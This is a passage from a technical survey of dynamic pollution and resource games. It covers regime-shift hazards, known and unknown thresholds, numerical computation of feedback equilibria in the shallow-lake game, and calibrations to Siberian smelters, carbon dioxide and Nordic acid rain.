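The result that a constant threat lowers emissions depends on the linear rule. Nkuiya (2015), in *Transboundary pollution game with potential shift in damages*, also allows nonlinear rules. The threat can then raise or lower both emissions and initial welfare, because there are several equilibria both before the shift and when no shift can occur. The same holds when the hazard depends on emissions.

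### A risk that grows with the stock

If a dirtier lake is more likely to shift, the countries can buy time by emitting less. Let the hazard be h(P), with slope h′, and let L be the discounted payoff that one country would lose if the shift happened now. In a lake held at a constant stock, and leaving out the neighbour's reaction, the shadow price is

(c + hq₁ + h′L)/(r + k + h),

where q₁ is again the price after the shift. The new term h′L is the value of delay, because one more unit of pollution raises the yearly chance of losing L by h′. The h in the denominator is still there, making the future count for less.

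Suppose that h = 0.002P, so that the hazard is 3% at a stock of 15. If the shift doubled the damage at that stock, each country would lose about 5. The price would then be (0.03 + 0.015 + 0.01)/0.15 = 0.367, compared with 0.30 for a constant hazard of 3%. If the shift instead killed the lake, with the same loss of 5, the price would be 0.267, slightly above the 0.25 with no threat. If that loss were below 3.75, the discounting would outweigh the incentive to delay the shift, and the threat would raise emissions.

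Each country's price includes only its own L. Delay is a public good, so when country 1 cuts emissions to protect itself, country 2 benefits just as much, but neither country counts the other's benefit. A risk that depends on the stock therefore gives selfish countries a new reason to limit emissions and a new opportunity to free-ride.

De Zeeuw and He (2017), in *Managing a renewable resource facing the risk of a regime shift*, separate the same two forces for a single manager. If a larger stock makes a shift less likely, that effect alone favors caution. The adjustment needed after the shift can favor either caution or heavier use.

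The best-known work on these forces in a game also concerns resource use. In Sakamoto (2013), *A Dynamic Common-property Resource Problem with Potential Regime Shifts*, several users share a stock that grows at a constant rate, and they value both what they extract and what they leave. The threat of a shift changes their discount rate from r to

r + h × (the share of the resource's value that the shift would destroy).

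With a constant hazard rate h of 0.03 and a discount rate r of 0.04, users facing a shift that would halve the value of the resource act as if they discounted at 5.5%. They extract more slowly when they expect a better regime and faster when they expect a worse one, which worsens overuse.

That conclusion, like Koulovatianos's result about pessimism in a fishery, does not carry over to a lake whose damage may double, because that shift makes restraint worth more. Of the shifts in the earlier table, only the death of the lake resembles Sakamoto's case. The direction of the effect varies even among resource games. In *Strategic Exploitation of a Common Resource under Environmental Risk*, Fesselmeyer and Santugini (2012) let an event change both the quantity and the quality of the resource, and find that anticipating it has an ambiguous effect on extraction and on the tragedy of the commons.

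Sakamoto reports that when the hazard falls as the resource grows, users with a large enough stock extract a smaller share than they would with no risk, even if the coming regime is bad. Below a certain stock, the resource is in a trap and declines whatever regime follows. However, the proof in the 2013 version fails because it assumes a value function with a constant that is the same at every stock, then solves for that constant separately at each one. No single value satisfies the equation at every stock. The journal version is Sakamoto (2014), *Dynamic resource management under the risk of regime shifts*. According to a later summary by Florian Diekert, it combines analytical and numerical methods and finds that the risk *may* lead to more cautious use among competing players. This weaker claim fits the price formula, where the value of delay can outweigh the extra discounting but does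 not always do so.

A risk that countries can influence may also make treaties easier to sustain. Nkuiya, Marrouch and Bahel (2014), in *International environmental agreements under endogenous uncertainty*, find that full cooperation is possible in their model only when the risk depends on what countries do. If the jump in damage is large enough, more countries can sign than the small groups that models usually predict. *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (2025) builds a treaty into a dynamic game with a tipping event. Members maximise their joint payoff, each outsider maximises its own, and all respond to the current temperature. Their value functions are quadratic both before and after tipping, so the backward method used for the lake's jump in damage still works when only some countries cooperate.

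### A threshold that can replace a treaty

In a model with a hazard rate, the shift eventually happens even if everyone stops polluting, unless the hazard can fall to zero. In *Threatening thresholds?*, Diekert (2017) criticises this implication. If the real cause is instead a fixed threshold, players who stay at a level that has proved safe face no further risk.

In Diekert's game, which is also about resource use, several users draw on a reservoir that refills every year. If they take more than a threshold T in total, saltwater gets in and ruins it permanently. When everyone knows T, taking exactly T between them is an equilibrium if T is large enough, because a user who takes more gains for one year and gets nothing afterwards. Emptying the reservoir immediately is also an equilibrium, since nobody gains by holding back if the others will ruin it anyway.

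The minimum T depends on the number of users. Suppose each user's utility is the square root of their consumption and their annual discount factor is 0.8. With ten users, staying at the threshold is an equilibrium if it lets them use at least 29% of the reservoir, while with two users 8% is enough. A planner would preserve the reservoir whenever the users could use at least 4% of it.

The pollution game can work in the same way. Suppose that raising the lake's pollution stock above 7 would cause each country an extra 0.1 of damage a year forever. To hold the stock at 7, each country emits 0.28 and gets a discounted payoff of −0.1. If one country crosses the threshold and both then follow the linear rule, each gets −4.6. Even if both cooperated fully after the crossing, each would get only −2.0, so neither crosses.

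Jaakkola and Wagener's equilibrium with a threshold at 4.40 deterred cheating in the same way, but that threshold existed only in the countries' rules, and they had reason to renegotiate it after an overshoot. They cannot renegotiate a threshold set by the sediment, but they cannot choose its position either. A threshold at 7 keeps the lake cleaner than the linear rule's 9.50, but far from the cooperative 4.84. One above 9.50 has no effect on countries that start with a clean lake and follow the linear rule. Random shocks also weaken the arrangement, because a flood can push a lake held at 7 past the threshold, and the countries would have to keep a safety margin that each would be tempted to use up.

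### A threshold that nobody has located

Suppose the users of Diekert's reservoir know only that a total use of s has been safe so far. If they take more, they learn whether the new level is safe, but not how close a safe level is to the threshold.

The best plan for a single owner is to increase use once or not at all. A given increase has the same chance of hitting the threshold whether it is made in one step or ten, and spreading it out only postpones the gain. The step is smaller when the owner already has a higher safe level of use, because there is less to gain and more to lose.

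Diekert proves that competing users have a *cautious equilibrium* with the same pattern. If s is high enough, they stay at s forever. Otherwise they increase their use once and, if the reservoir survives, do not increase it again. Each user keeps the whole immediate gain from taking more and bears only part of the risk, and both push the step above the optimum. But a successful step also shows everyone that a higher level is safe, and because no user counts this benefit to others, the step is smaller than it would otherwise be.

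With square-root utility and a threshold equally likely to be anywhere between zero and the full reservoir, users stay put if s is at least the following share of the reservoir:

| Number of users | Discount factor 0.8 | Discount factor 0.96 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimum for any number | 38% | 34% |
| 2 | 43% | 35% |
| 5 | 53% | 38% |
| 10 | 64% | 41% |

At a discount factor of 0.96, which corresponds to the lake's rate of 4%, two users who do not cooperate behave almost exactly as a planner would. But suppose users are more impatient, with a discount factor of 0.8, and half the reservoir is known to be safe. A planner then takes no more than that half, while five users take a step with an 8% chance of ruining the reservoir and ten users take one with a 50% chance. If the reservoir survives, it is best to stop at the new level, so the harm comes entirely from the size of that one step.

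Emptying the reservoir at once is still an equilibrium here. In Diekert's example with ten users, for a wide range of safe levels, a user who thinks there is an even chance that all the others will be reckless does better by being cautious. This makes the cautious equilibrium more credible, although he also cites an experiment in which participants failed to coordinate on it.

The highest stock so far is the lake's equivalent of a safe level of use. Suppose it is 6 and each country emits 0.24 to keep it there. To hold the lake one unit higher, country 1 has to emit an extra tonne now and an extra 0.08 tonnes a year from then on. At a marginal benefit of 0.76, these emissions are worth 2.28 to country 1, and they cause it 1.5 in extra damage. It therefore gains 0.78 before counting the risk of crossing the threshold, which it faces only once. If that risk is 5%, country 1's loss from the disaster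 has to be at least 15.6, or 0.62 a year for ever, to deter it from raising the stock above 6. Country 2 would suffer the same 1.5 in damage and face the same risk without gaining anything.

Unlike the users of Diekert's reservoir, the countries sharing the lake harm one another even if no disaster ever comes. The reservoir refills every year, so its users impose only the risk of disaster on one another, which is why staying at a safe level can be fully optimal there. When Diekert replaces the reservoir with a mine that does not refill, fear of collapse can limit extraction for a while, but it cannot produce the optimal path. The users may still do better on average than they would without a threshold, because the threat temporarily reduces their usual overuse.

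Diekert's result that users experiment only once still holds if the collapse comes some years after they cross the threshold. It can fail if the damage depends on how far they overshoot, because taking several small steps then limits the harm from the step that crosses the threshold.

The choice between a hazard rate and a fixed threshold therefore affects what a model implies about risk. If the lake's stock has stayed at 6 for thirty years without a shift, a constant hazard of 3% implies that a shift is as likely next year as in any earlier year. A fixed threshold implies that 6 is safe and that only a higher stock could cause a shift. A hazard rate is more suitable when an outside event such as a heatwave would set off the shift, and a fixed threshold when the stock alone would.

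## Computing equilibria when the ecology is nonlinear: the lake game

In the last section the modeller assumed a threshold. In a shallow lake, thresholds follow from the biology, because the mud releases more of its old phosphorus as the water gets dirtier. With this feedback in the stock equation, the emission rule no longer has a formula, so modellers have to compute it numerically.

### One level of emissions, two lakes

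Mäler, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw (2000), in *The Economics of Shallow Lakes*, which a journal published in 2003, describe how a clear lake turns green. Floating algae cloud the water and keep light from the plants on the bottom. When the plants die, the water fleas that graze on the algae disappear too. The stock equation becomes

dP/dt = ΣE − kP + R(P), with R(P) = P²/(P² + 1).

R is the phosphorus that the lake recycles. It is close to zero in clear water, then rises steeply and levels off. Mäler and colleagues choose units of stock and time in which R never exceeds 1, and set k (their b) at 0.6, which is not comparable with the base value of 0.08.

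If total emissions stay at 0.1, a lake that starts with a stock below 0.5 settles at 0.33, where it is clear. A lake that starts above 0.5 settles at 1, where it is murky.

If emissions into a clear lake rise slowly, the stock rises slowly too, reaching 0.41 when emissions reach 0.1021. This is a *tipping point*, because with slightly higher emissions no clear state exists and the stock climbs to 1.02. To make the lake clear again, emissions have to fall to about 0.09, not just back to 0.1. The stock then drops from 0.79 to 0.24. This difference between the emission levels at which the lake tips and recovers is called *hysteresis*.

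The decay rate k determines how the lake responds to emissions. If k is above 0.65, each level of emissions leads to one long-run stock. Between 0.5 and 0.65, the lake can tip into a murky state, but lower emissions can restore it. At 0.5 or below, a murky lake stays murky even if all emissions stop.

### Cooperation and open-loop plans

In the lake game, each country's yearly payoff is ln E − cP². The logarithm makes the best total emissions independent of the number of countries, so adding countries does not change the cooperative stock. Mäler and colleagues use c = 1 and r = 0.03.

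The familiar shadow price still applies in a steady state, with one change. An extra unit of phosphorus also causes extra recycling, R′, so it fades at the rate k − R′ instead of k. Setting the marginal benefit equal to the harm to all countries gives

r + k − R′ = 2cP × total emissions.

At the cooperative stock of 0.353, k − R′ is 0.041, so recycling cancels more than 90% of the decay of an extra unit. A ministry that measured k correctly but ignored recycling from the mud would badly underestimate the harm from that unit.

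With open-loop plans, each country counts only its own harm, so the right-hand side is divided by n. Two countries therefore act like a single planner who cares half as much about the lake. The equation now has three solutions, 0.393 (clear), 0.908 (unstable) and 1.58 (murky). Each country's yearly payoff is −3.13 at the clear state and −4.65 at the murky one, against −3.11 under cooperation.

Whether the lake ends up clear or murky depends on its initial stock. The dividing stock is a *Skiba point*, at which the paths to the two states have the same value. The clear open-loop state is also precarious, because its emissions are less than 0.1% below the tipping point. Cooperative emissions are only about 1% below it.

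A lake can be murky even when its users cooperate. In a simpler version with constant emissions, Mäler and colleagues find that a planner prefers the murky state if c is 0.36 or less, because farming is then worth more than the lake.

They also ask whether a tax could bring countries with open-loop plans to the cooperative stock. The ideal tax would change continuously, so they consider a constant tax, set to produce the optimal emissions at that stock. With two countries, this tax brings the lake to the cooperative stock from either of the untaxed steady states. With 100 countries, the taxed game has a second stable steady state at a stock of 1.00, and a lake that starts dirty may never become clear.

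### Smooth rules that run out

Kossioris and colleagues, in the 2008 journal version of their paper, look for feedback rules. The best emissions satisfy E = −1/V′, and the method that gave the slope equation for smooth rules in the linear-quadratic game now gives

E′ = E(r + k − R′ − 2cPE) / (kP − R − E).

This equation has no explicit solution. Kossioris and colleagues pick a possible steady state, where nE = kP − R, and solve the equation numerically in both directions from there. They then simulate the lake under each rule and, for each starting stock, keep the rule with the highest payoff.

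None of the rules covers every stock level. For the two-country lake, they find no usable rule below a stock of 0.17, so they cannot say what happens in a lake that starts clean. If the lake starts above 0.38, the best rule brings it down to 0.38. If it starts between 0.17 and 0.38, the countries would later want to replace the rule that was best at the outset, so they have to coordinate repeatedly as the stock rises.

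The figure of 0.38 has a simple explanation. With recycling, the earlier condition for a stable steady state becomes E′ < (k − R′)/n. Combined with the slope equation, this requires

nr + k − R′ < 2cP × total emissions.

This is the cooperative condition with nr in place of r. The lowest stock that a smooth rule can sustain is therefore the one a planner would choose if the discount rate were n times as high, which extends the earlier result for two countries in the linear-quadratic game. Feedback rules thus come close to cooperation when there are few countries and they are patient.

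| Number of countries | Lowest stock that a smooth rule can hold |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.53 |
| 6 | 1.35 |

The first two values match those that Kossioris and colleagues computed. With three countries, the feedback stock (0.417) is higher than the clear open-loop stock (0.412), whereas with two countries it is lower. Adding a sixth country makes it impossible to keep the lake clear with such rules, even though the biology and the payoffs have not changed. Because small changes in a parameter can alter the outcome this much, Wagener's *Shallow lake economics run deep* classifies the kinds of solution in bifurcation diagrams instead of solving one case at a time.

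Equilibria with nearby steady states can also differ in payoff. Kossioris and colleagues find that their best feedback equilibrium generally yields a lower payoff than the open-loop equilibrium because of the path it takes to the steady state.

### A rule for every stock

Some of the smooth rules end where their graph becomes vertical. Dockner and Wagener (2014), in *Markov perfect Nash equilibria in models with a single capital stock*, get past such points by tracing each graph as a curve, with stock and emissions both depending on a third variable, s:

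dP/ds = E − kP + R

dE/ds = −E(r + k − R′ − 2cPE)

Dividing the second equation by the first recovers the slope equation, but the curve can now turn round and continue. The variable s is not time. They then build a rule from pieces of these curves, allowing emissions to jump only where the value is the same on both sides of the jump.

At k = 0.65, c = 0.5 and r = 0.03, they find an equilibrium rule that covers every stock and has a jump. This k is just above the range with hysteresis, so a rule can jump even when each constant level of emissions leads to a single stock. The number of countries does not appear in the equations, and the jump comes at the same stock as for a lone manager. The number still affects how the stock changes over time, because n countries following the rule emit n times as much as one. Dockner and Wagener note that with many countries, no rule of this family can keep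 the lake in a clear state, even if the rule covers only part of the range of stocks.

### Why the usual methods fail

Drawing curves works for one stock and identical countries. For anything larger, modellers need an algorithm, and the standard ones have trouble with jumps.

*Collocation* approximates the value function by a sum of smooth functions and makes the HJB equation hold at chosen stocks. But where emissions jump, the value function has a kink, which smooth functions reproduce badly. The HJB equation can also have more than one solution. In the lake game, once the best emissions are put in, it reads

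rV = ln E − cP² − n + (kP − R)/E.

For a given stock and value, two levels of E usually satisfy this equation. In the two-country lake, at a stock of 0.38 and with the value of staying there forever, they are 0.051 and 0.25. The first keeps the stock steady and the second raises it rapidly. A solver can therefore return the wrong level even though it satisfies the equation.

*Value-function iteration* divides time into short steps. It starts from a guess for V, finds the best emissions at each stock, updates V and repeats. Cai and colleagues point out that if V is neither concave nor convex, the search for the best emissions may stop at a local peak. Short time steps also make the method slow. With a finite list of stocks and emissions, it can converge for one decision-maker but still may not converge in a game, because each country's best choice changes with the other's rule.

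For open-loop plans, the first-order conditions can also fail to identify the optimum. *From 0D to 1D spatial models using OCMat* (2015) solves a single manager's lake problem in which these conditions have three steady states, two of which have the local properties of a stable optimum. Only one of the two is optimal, and the only way to find out which is to compare the payoffs of whole paths.

Cai and colleagues make that comparison for their open-loop equilibria. They compute all the steady states, find a path to each steady state the lake can reach, and keep the path with the highest payoff. To handle the infinite horizon, they replace time t with 1 − e^(−λt), which runs from 0 to 1 and compresses the long approach to the steady state.

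### Updating the rule and the value together

Cai and colleagues compute feedback equilibria by alternating between the HJB equation and the definition of the value function. With one stock, the procedure is as follows.

1. Choose a grid of stocks. They use 601 points from 0 to 6. Guess the value at each point by supposing that the lake stays there for ever, then adjust the guesses so that the value always falls as the stock rises. The slope of this function gives a first emission rule, and simulating that rule gives a better first guess for the value.
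2. Update the rule. At each stock, put the current value into the HJB equation and solve for E. If there are two solutions, take the one closest to the previous rule. Once the rule and the value have almost stopped changing, take the one for which −1/E is closest to the measured slope of V. Join the points with straight lines.
3. Update the value. Start the lake at each grid point, let every country follow the new rule, and add up the discounted payoffs. The new value is the average of this total and the old value.
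4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until neither the rule nor the value changes noticeably.

Step 3 makes kinks manageable because adding up payoffs along a path does not require a slope. Step 2 still requires the slope to choose between two solutions, and this choice is least reliable near a jump.

The procedure assumes that all countries follow the same rule. It never tests what happens when one country departs from the rule while the others keep to it, so convergence alone does not establish an equilibrium. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their equations are necessary but not sufficient conditions for an equilibrium, and that the equilibrium they find may not be the best one.

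### Results with the mud held fixed

Cai and colleagues use parameters estimated for Lake Mendota in Wisconsin:

dP/dt = ΣE − 0.85P + 0.019M × P²/(P² + 2.4²)

M is the phosphorus in the mud, which they first hold constant. Dividing stocks by 2.4 turns this equation into the earlier one, with k = 107/M. As M rises from 179 to 240, k falls from 0.6 to 0.45, which is in the irreversible range. The equation uses an exponent of 2 rather than the estimated 8, which would make recycling switch on much more abruptly, so the results describe a stylised lake more than Mendota itself.

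The table gives the stable stocks, including those from the later calculations in which the mud changes.

| Phosphorus in the mud | Countries | Cooperation | Feedback rules | Open-loop plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 179 | 2 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.95 or 3.81 |
| Fixed at 179 | 3 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.99 or 4.56 |
| Fixed at 240 | 2 | 0.60 or 4.65 | 0.62 or 4.68 | 0.63 or 5.28 |
| Fixed at 240 | 3 | 0.60 or 4.65 | 0.64 or 4.70 | 0.64 or 5.80 |
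| Changes over time | 2 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.87 or 3.37 |
| Changes over time | 3 | 0.78 | 0.87 | Murky only |

At M = 179, feedback rules bring the lake to a clear state from any starting stock, as cooperation does, but under open-loop plans a lake that starts dirty stays dirty. From the dirtiest starting point, each of the two countries gets a discounted payoff of −67 under cooperation, −71 under feedback rules and −86 under open-loop plans.

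In Cai and colleagues' figures, open-loop plans give higher welfare than feedback rules when the lake starts clean. Two countries get −43 each with open-loop plans and −44 with feedback rules, and open-loop plans also do better with three countries. These results are an exception to the paper's conclusion that open-loop plans consistently give lower welfare. Responding to the stock helps most when the lake is polluted and has to be restored.

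At M = 240, the dividing stock is nearly the same in all three solutions, between 1.40 and 1.48. This is because above 1.48, recycling exceeds decay even with no emissions, so neither a treaty nor a threat can restore the lake while the mud stays as it is.

The feedback stocks at M = 179 look slightly too low. This is the lake that Mäler and colleagues studied, in different units, so the condition with nr applies. Under that condition, the lowest stock that can be stable from both sides is 0.92 for two countries and 1.00 for three, but the reported stocks are 0.88 and 0.92. A lower stable stock would require a jump that pushes the stock back from both sides, which Jaakkola and Wagener rule out.

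Numerical error may explain the difference. Holding the lake at 0.92 instead of 0.88 lowers a country's discounted payoff by only about 0.2 out of 45, so a small error in the computed payoff can produce a large error in the steady state. With the corrected figures, the feedback stock is 8% above the cooperative one for two countries and 18% for three, instead of the published 4% and 8%. The two solutions are still close, but the gap grows faster with the number of countries than in the published results.

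### Letting the mud change

Phosphorus that settles out of the water builds up in the mud, and recycling and permanent burial remove it:

dM/dt = 0.7P − 0.001M − 0.019M × P²/(P² + 2.4²)

The value function now depends on two stocks, P and M, and the HJB equation contains the function's slope with respect to each. Cai and colleagues therefore add a step that estimates the slope with respect to M from neighbouring grid points. They use a grid of 201 by 201 points, with P from 0 to 6 and M from 150 to 200.

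Two countries with feedback rules end up at P = 0.81 and M = 193, very close to the cooperative 0.78 and 194. Three countries end up at 0.87 and 190. Away from the steady state, countries emit more than they would under cooperation, but their payoffs are only slightly lower. All four paths simulated from the corners of the grid lead to the clear state. To their knowledge, these are the first feedback equilibria for the lake game with two stocks.

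Open-loop plans do worse here too. With two countries the lake can end up clear or murky, and with three it always ends up murky.

The mud changes so slowly that, with time in years, a gap between M and its resting level takes more than two centuries to halve in a clear lake. Even so, holding M fixed can make a recovery that takes decades appear impossible. In a model with fixed M, a murky lake with M = 240 never recovers, even if emissions stop completely. If M can vary, it falls below 215 about 35 years after emissions stop, which raises k above 0.5 and allows the water to clear.

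That delay can be part of a good plan. Cai and colleagues describe earlier work by Grass, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw on a single manager who starts with M = 240. At certain stocks the manager is indifferent between clearing the lake at once and leaving it murky for a while, and both paths end at the same clear state. Cai and colleagues' results do not show what competing countries would do in such a lake, because the grid for the feedback equilibria stops at M = 200.

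The computation is also less accurate with two stocks. In the murkier part of the grid, the computed rule and the slope of the value function often agree to only two digits. Errors are large along the curve that separates the direct route to the clear state from the one that passes through murky water. There the equation in step 2 sometimes has no solution, and the algorithm keeps the previous emissions. Cai and colleagues argue that the errors do not spread, because no path enters the affected region from outside.

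### Checks to demand

The most important check is whether one country could gain by deviating from the computed rule while its neighbours follow it. This requires solving for that country's best reply and comparing payoffs from many starting stocks. Standard dynamic programming is more dependable here than in the full game because there is only one decision-maker. The cooperative rule failed this check in the linear-quadratic game. Cai and colleagues' final check is weaker. They compare the rule with −1/V′, which tests only whether a small change in emissions would raise the payoff, and this test cannot be applied at the jumps, where V′ does not exist.

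For one stock and identical countries, Jaakkola and Wagener give three conditions for emission rules with jumps. The value function must fall as the stock rises. At a jump, it must be at least as high as the payoff from holding the lake at that stock forever. Emissions must not jump in a way that pushes the stock toward the jump from both sides. Anyone with the computed rule and value function can test all three in minutes.

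The modeller should next halve the grid spacing and the time step, lengthen the simulated horizon, and report the steady states and payoffs each time. Cai and colleagues say they chose their settings so that further refinement had little effect. A finer grid narrows the region around a kink where the slope is wrong, but does not remove it. Payoffs can also look settled while the steady state is still moving, as the small difference between 0.88 and 0.92 suggests.

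The starting guess matters because the algorithm may not converge from a poor one, and because step 2 at first favours emissions close to the previous rule. In a game with several equilibria, such as the linear-quadratic one, different guesses can lead to different equilibria. A paper that presents a single solution should report which guesses led to it and what the others gave.

Finally, the program should recover known solutions. Without recycling and with the original quadratic payoffs, the base values should give E = 0.697 − 0.0333P when the first guess is close to that rule. They should also give the cooperative rule, E = 0.493 − 0.0618P, from any reasonable guess, since a planner has only one solution. Cai and colleagues checked their cooperative solutions against an existing program and, for fixed mud, against their own open-loop method. Those comparisons involve a single decision-maker,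 so they do not test how the code handles neighbours' reactions.

A reviewer of Kossioris and colleagues' paper suggested solving the lake game by multiplying the recycling term by a small number and correcting the linear-quadratic solution step by step. A modeller can raise that number gradually from zero to one, using each solution as the starting guess for the next. If the rule changes abruptly, either it has developed a jump or the program has moved to another equilibrium, and the modeller should run the deviation check again.

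## Fitting the model to real pollutants and testing it against behaviour

A program that recovers every known solution still gives wrong answers if its inputs don't describe the real pollutant. The values in the lake example, A = 1, k = 0.08 and s = 0.01, were assumptions. For a real lake, someone has to estimate them and decide whether the neighbours are as far-sighted, and the water as well mixed, as in the model.

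### Where the numbers come from

The decay rate k can be estimated from a mass balance. If the two countries together emit 0.80 in a year and the stock rises by 0.16 from a level of about 8, decay must have removed the other 0.64, which gives k = 0.08. But with shocks to decay of σ = 0.2, an estimate from a single year has a standard error of 0.2, more than twice the rate itself.

The benefit function needs two numbers, the amount a country would emit if nobody restrained it (A) and the slope of its marginal abatement cost (a). In money terms, the benefit is a(AE − E²/2) and the damage is ŝP²/2. Dividing both by a gives the form used so far, with s = ŝ/a. If the marginal cost of abatement rises by €2 a tonne with each further tonne cut per year, and each tonne in the lake adds €0.02 a year to the damage from the next one, s is 0.01. As a check, A must be in tonnes a year and s in per year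 squared.

Damage is the hardest part of the model to measure. Inferring it from what governments do requires assuming beforehand how far the countries cooperate, so a model fitted this way can't then show how far they do. Suppose that the lake has settled at 9.50, with each country emitting 0.38 and so acting on a shadow price of 0.62. The damage parameter s that fits is 0.010 if the countries follow the linear feedback rule, 0.0078 if they follow open-loop plans and 0.0039 if they cooperate.

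### Three smelters with one owner

*A Pollution Control Problem for the Aluminum Production in Eastern Siberia* (Gromova, Tur and Barsuk, 2020) models the aluminium smelters at Krasnoyarsk, Bratsk and Irkutsk as players who share a common stock of air pollution. The model is a linear-state game with open-loop plans, no discounting and a finite horizon. A smelter that emits u earns u(b − u/2) and pays a fine of d on each tonne in the common stock.

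Gromova and colleagues take the data from company accounts and state reports for 2016. They set b equal to a smelter's operating profit divided by its emissions, and d equal to its pollution payments divided by the emissions of all three. The published accounts combine the profits of Bratsk and Irkutsk, so the researchers split the total in proportion to aluminium output.

| Smelter | Operating profit (million roubles) | Actual emissions (tonnes) | b, the most it would emit in the model | Fine d |
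|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk | 3,412 | 57,800 | 59,035 | 525 |
| Bratsk | 2,980 | 83,579 | 35,649 | 352 |
| Irkutsk | 1,231 | 25,694 | 47,907 | 113 |

The parameter b is calculated as profit divided by emissions, which gives a price in roubles per tonne, but the model uses it as a quantity of emissions. The modelled emissions for Krasnoyarsk are about right by accident, but Bratsk, the largest polluter of the three, becomes the smallest. If the accounts were in thousands of roubles, every smelter's modelled emissions would be a thousand times smaller.

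The assumed decay rate is 0.02 in bad winter weather, when temperature inversions and weak winds trap the pollution, and 0.2 in normal weather. The annual data imply that time is in years, which makes the horizon of 0.4 about five months. A decay rate of 0.2 per year would leave half of the pollution in the air after three and a half years, which is hard to believe of smelter fumes.

Cooperation lowers total emissions by about 0.6% at the start of a bad-weather period, and by less later on. The joint gain is 14,700 roubles in bad weather, or about 0.001% of payoffs of 1.4 billion, and 14,000 roubles in normal weather. Gromova and colleagues conclude that bad weather gives the smelters more reason to cooperate. This is true because pollution then lasts longer, but neither gain would cover the cost of negotiating.

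The gain is so small mainly because the horizon is short. Smelters pay no fines after five months, so a tonne emitted today costs a smelter at most 0.4 times d. With an infinite horizon, the lake's discount rate of 4% and normal weather, the same tonne would cost 4.2 times d, and cooperation would be worth about 12 million roubles a year. Correcting the units has a smaller effect. If the benefit functions reproduce each smelter's actual profit and emissions, the five-month gain in bad weather falls to about 8,400 roubles.

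The Irkutsk smelter pays the lowest fine and would lose about 5,500 roubles by cooperating without compensation. Gromova and colleagues therefore divide the joint payoff by the *Shapley value*, which pays each player the average of what it adds to the groups it could join. All three smelters then gain, Krasnoyarsk the most. But all three belong to one company, RUSAL, which could order the joint optimum itself. The model also counts only the smelters' fines as damage, so "cooperation" means minimising RUSAL's bill, and harm to the people who breathe the air is left out.

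### Carbon that never leaves

A single decay rate describes carbon dioxide badly, because some of it leaves the atmosphere quickly and some stays for thousands of years. Boucekkine, Fabbri and colleagues (2025), in *An Integral Transformation Approach to Differential Games*, split the stock in two. Of each unit emitted, 20% stays for ever, 31% enters a part that decays at the rate φ, and the rest disappears at once. With damage of γ per unit of stock, the discounted harm to a country from one unit of emissions is γΦ, where

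Φ = 0.20/ρ + 0.31/(ρ + φ)

and ρ is the discount rate. This is the familiar c/(r + k) applied twice, with a decay rate of zero in the first term.

Their discount rate is 0.41 a decade, or about 4% a year, and φ is 0.5 a decade. These values give a Φ of 0.84, and the permanent part accounts for 59% of it. The decaying part halves in about 14 years. If it took 300 years to halve, Φ would rise by 46%.

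A single decay rate k of about 2.1% a year gives the same Φ here, but at half the discount rate r the matching decay rate is 1.6%. A one-stock model fitted at one discount rate therefore gives the wrong carbon price at another, and a sensitivity test that varies r without refitting k will mislead.

The two players are a "global north" and a "global south". Each uses a polluting input to produce goods, has logarithmic utility from consumption in the main case, and can spend on abatement. The south is half as productive as the north unless the north transfers technology to it. γ is 0.0125 for both players when damage is equal, and 0.0075 for the north and 0.0175 for the south when it is unequal. Boucekkine and colleagues use these numbers as an illustration and don't calibrate them.

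In the logarithmic case, non-cooperation raises the final temperature by a little under 2°C, or about 50%, compared with a planner who can move resources freely between the two regions. The gap exceeds 5°C when the value of extra consumption falls slowly as consumption rises, and nearly disappears when it falls quickly. This planner also produces everything in the more productive north, so the gap reflects both free riding and production in the less productive region. A second planner, who must keep each region within its own budget, chooses similar total emissions to the first, which suggests that free riding accounts for most of the gap.

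With logarithmic utility, unequal damage makes the non-cooperative outcome worse. The emissions from producing a country's consumption are proportional to 1/(γΦ), so halving a country's damage doubles them. Before abatement, the two regions' total emissions are twice what the second planner would choose if damage is equal, and 2.4 times if it is unequal. In the linear lake game, where a country emits A − q, dividing the same damage unequally leaves total emissions unchanged. Whether unequal damage adds to pollution therefore depends on the shape of the benefit function.

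### Sulphur between Finland, Russia and Estonia

Data on who pollutes whom are better for acid rain, because meteorologists track how sulphur travels. *The acid rain game as a resource allocation process* (Kaitala, Maler and Tulkens, 1993) divides Finland, Estonia and the nearby parts of Russia into seven areas and combines the sulphur transport figures with estimates of abatement costs and damage.

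Their method needs less information than the games described so far. Negotiators need to know only what the next tonne of abatement would cost in each area and what harm the next tonne of sulphur would do. They cut emissions a little where the benefit exceeds the cost, measure again and repeat until no such cut remains. A payment scheme shares the costs so that no country's total cost rises at any step and no group of countries would do better with a plan of its own.

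The cuts are uneven. Kola, in Russia's far north-west, cuts its emissions by 77% and Estonia by 44%, while most other areas cut by 3% to 13%. Abatement is cheapest in Kola, and the estimated damage from an extra unit of sulphur is about twenty times higher across the border in northern Finland. Northern Finland cuts nothing because its sulphur reaches none of the other areas.

Cooperation saves the three countries 688 million Finnish marks, but Estonia would lose without compensation, so the plan includes transfers of 297 million. If Estonia's marginal damage is twice the estimate, the joint saving rises only to 717 million and the transfers fall to 286 million. A country that values its environment more therefore receives a smaller payment for protecting it, so it has a reason to understate its damage.

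Kaitala and colleagues tie the damage to each year's deposition, so sulphur is a flow pollutant in this game. In reality the soil can neutralise a certain amount of acid each year, its *critical load*, and any acid beyond that depletes a reserve. Kaitala and colleagues concede that deposition in southern Finland, St Petersburg and Estonia may still be too high after the cuts, in which case the soil there would keep losing its reserve.

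When the reserve is treated as the stock, it stops shrinking only when deposition equals the critical load, so deposition is the same in any steady state, with or without a treaty. Cooperation affects how much of the reserve is left by then. Mäler and de Zeeuw solved a game of this kind and found that steady pollution stocks were about ten times as large under linear feedback rules as under open-loop plans. Mason (1997), in *Dynamic Pollution Games*, contradicts that figure and shows that the difference between the two stocks depends critically on how pollution travels between countries. In the lake, where both countries share all the pollution, the difference was 17%.

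### A neighbour that ignores the future

The players in these applications all weigh the future harm from their emissions, or at least the part they have to bear. Many governments don't, sometimes because they have no legal power to regulate. Benchekroun and Martín-Herrán point out in *The impact of foresight in a transboundary pollution game* that the US Environmental Protection Agency can act only under laws that Congress has passed. In their version of the Dockner–Long game, some countries emit a constant amount A regardless of the stock, while the others follow the linear feedback rule and know what their neighbours are doing.

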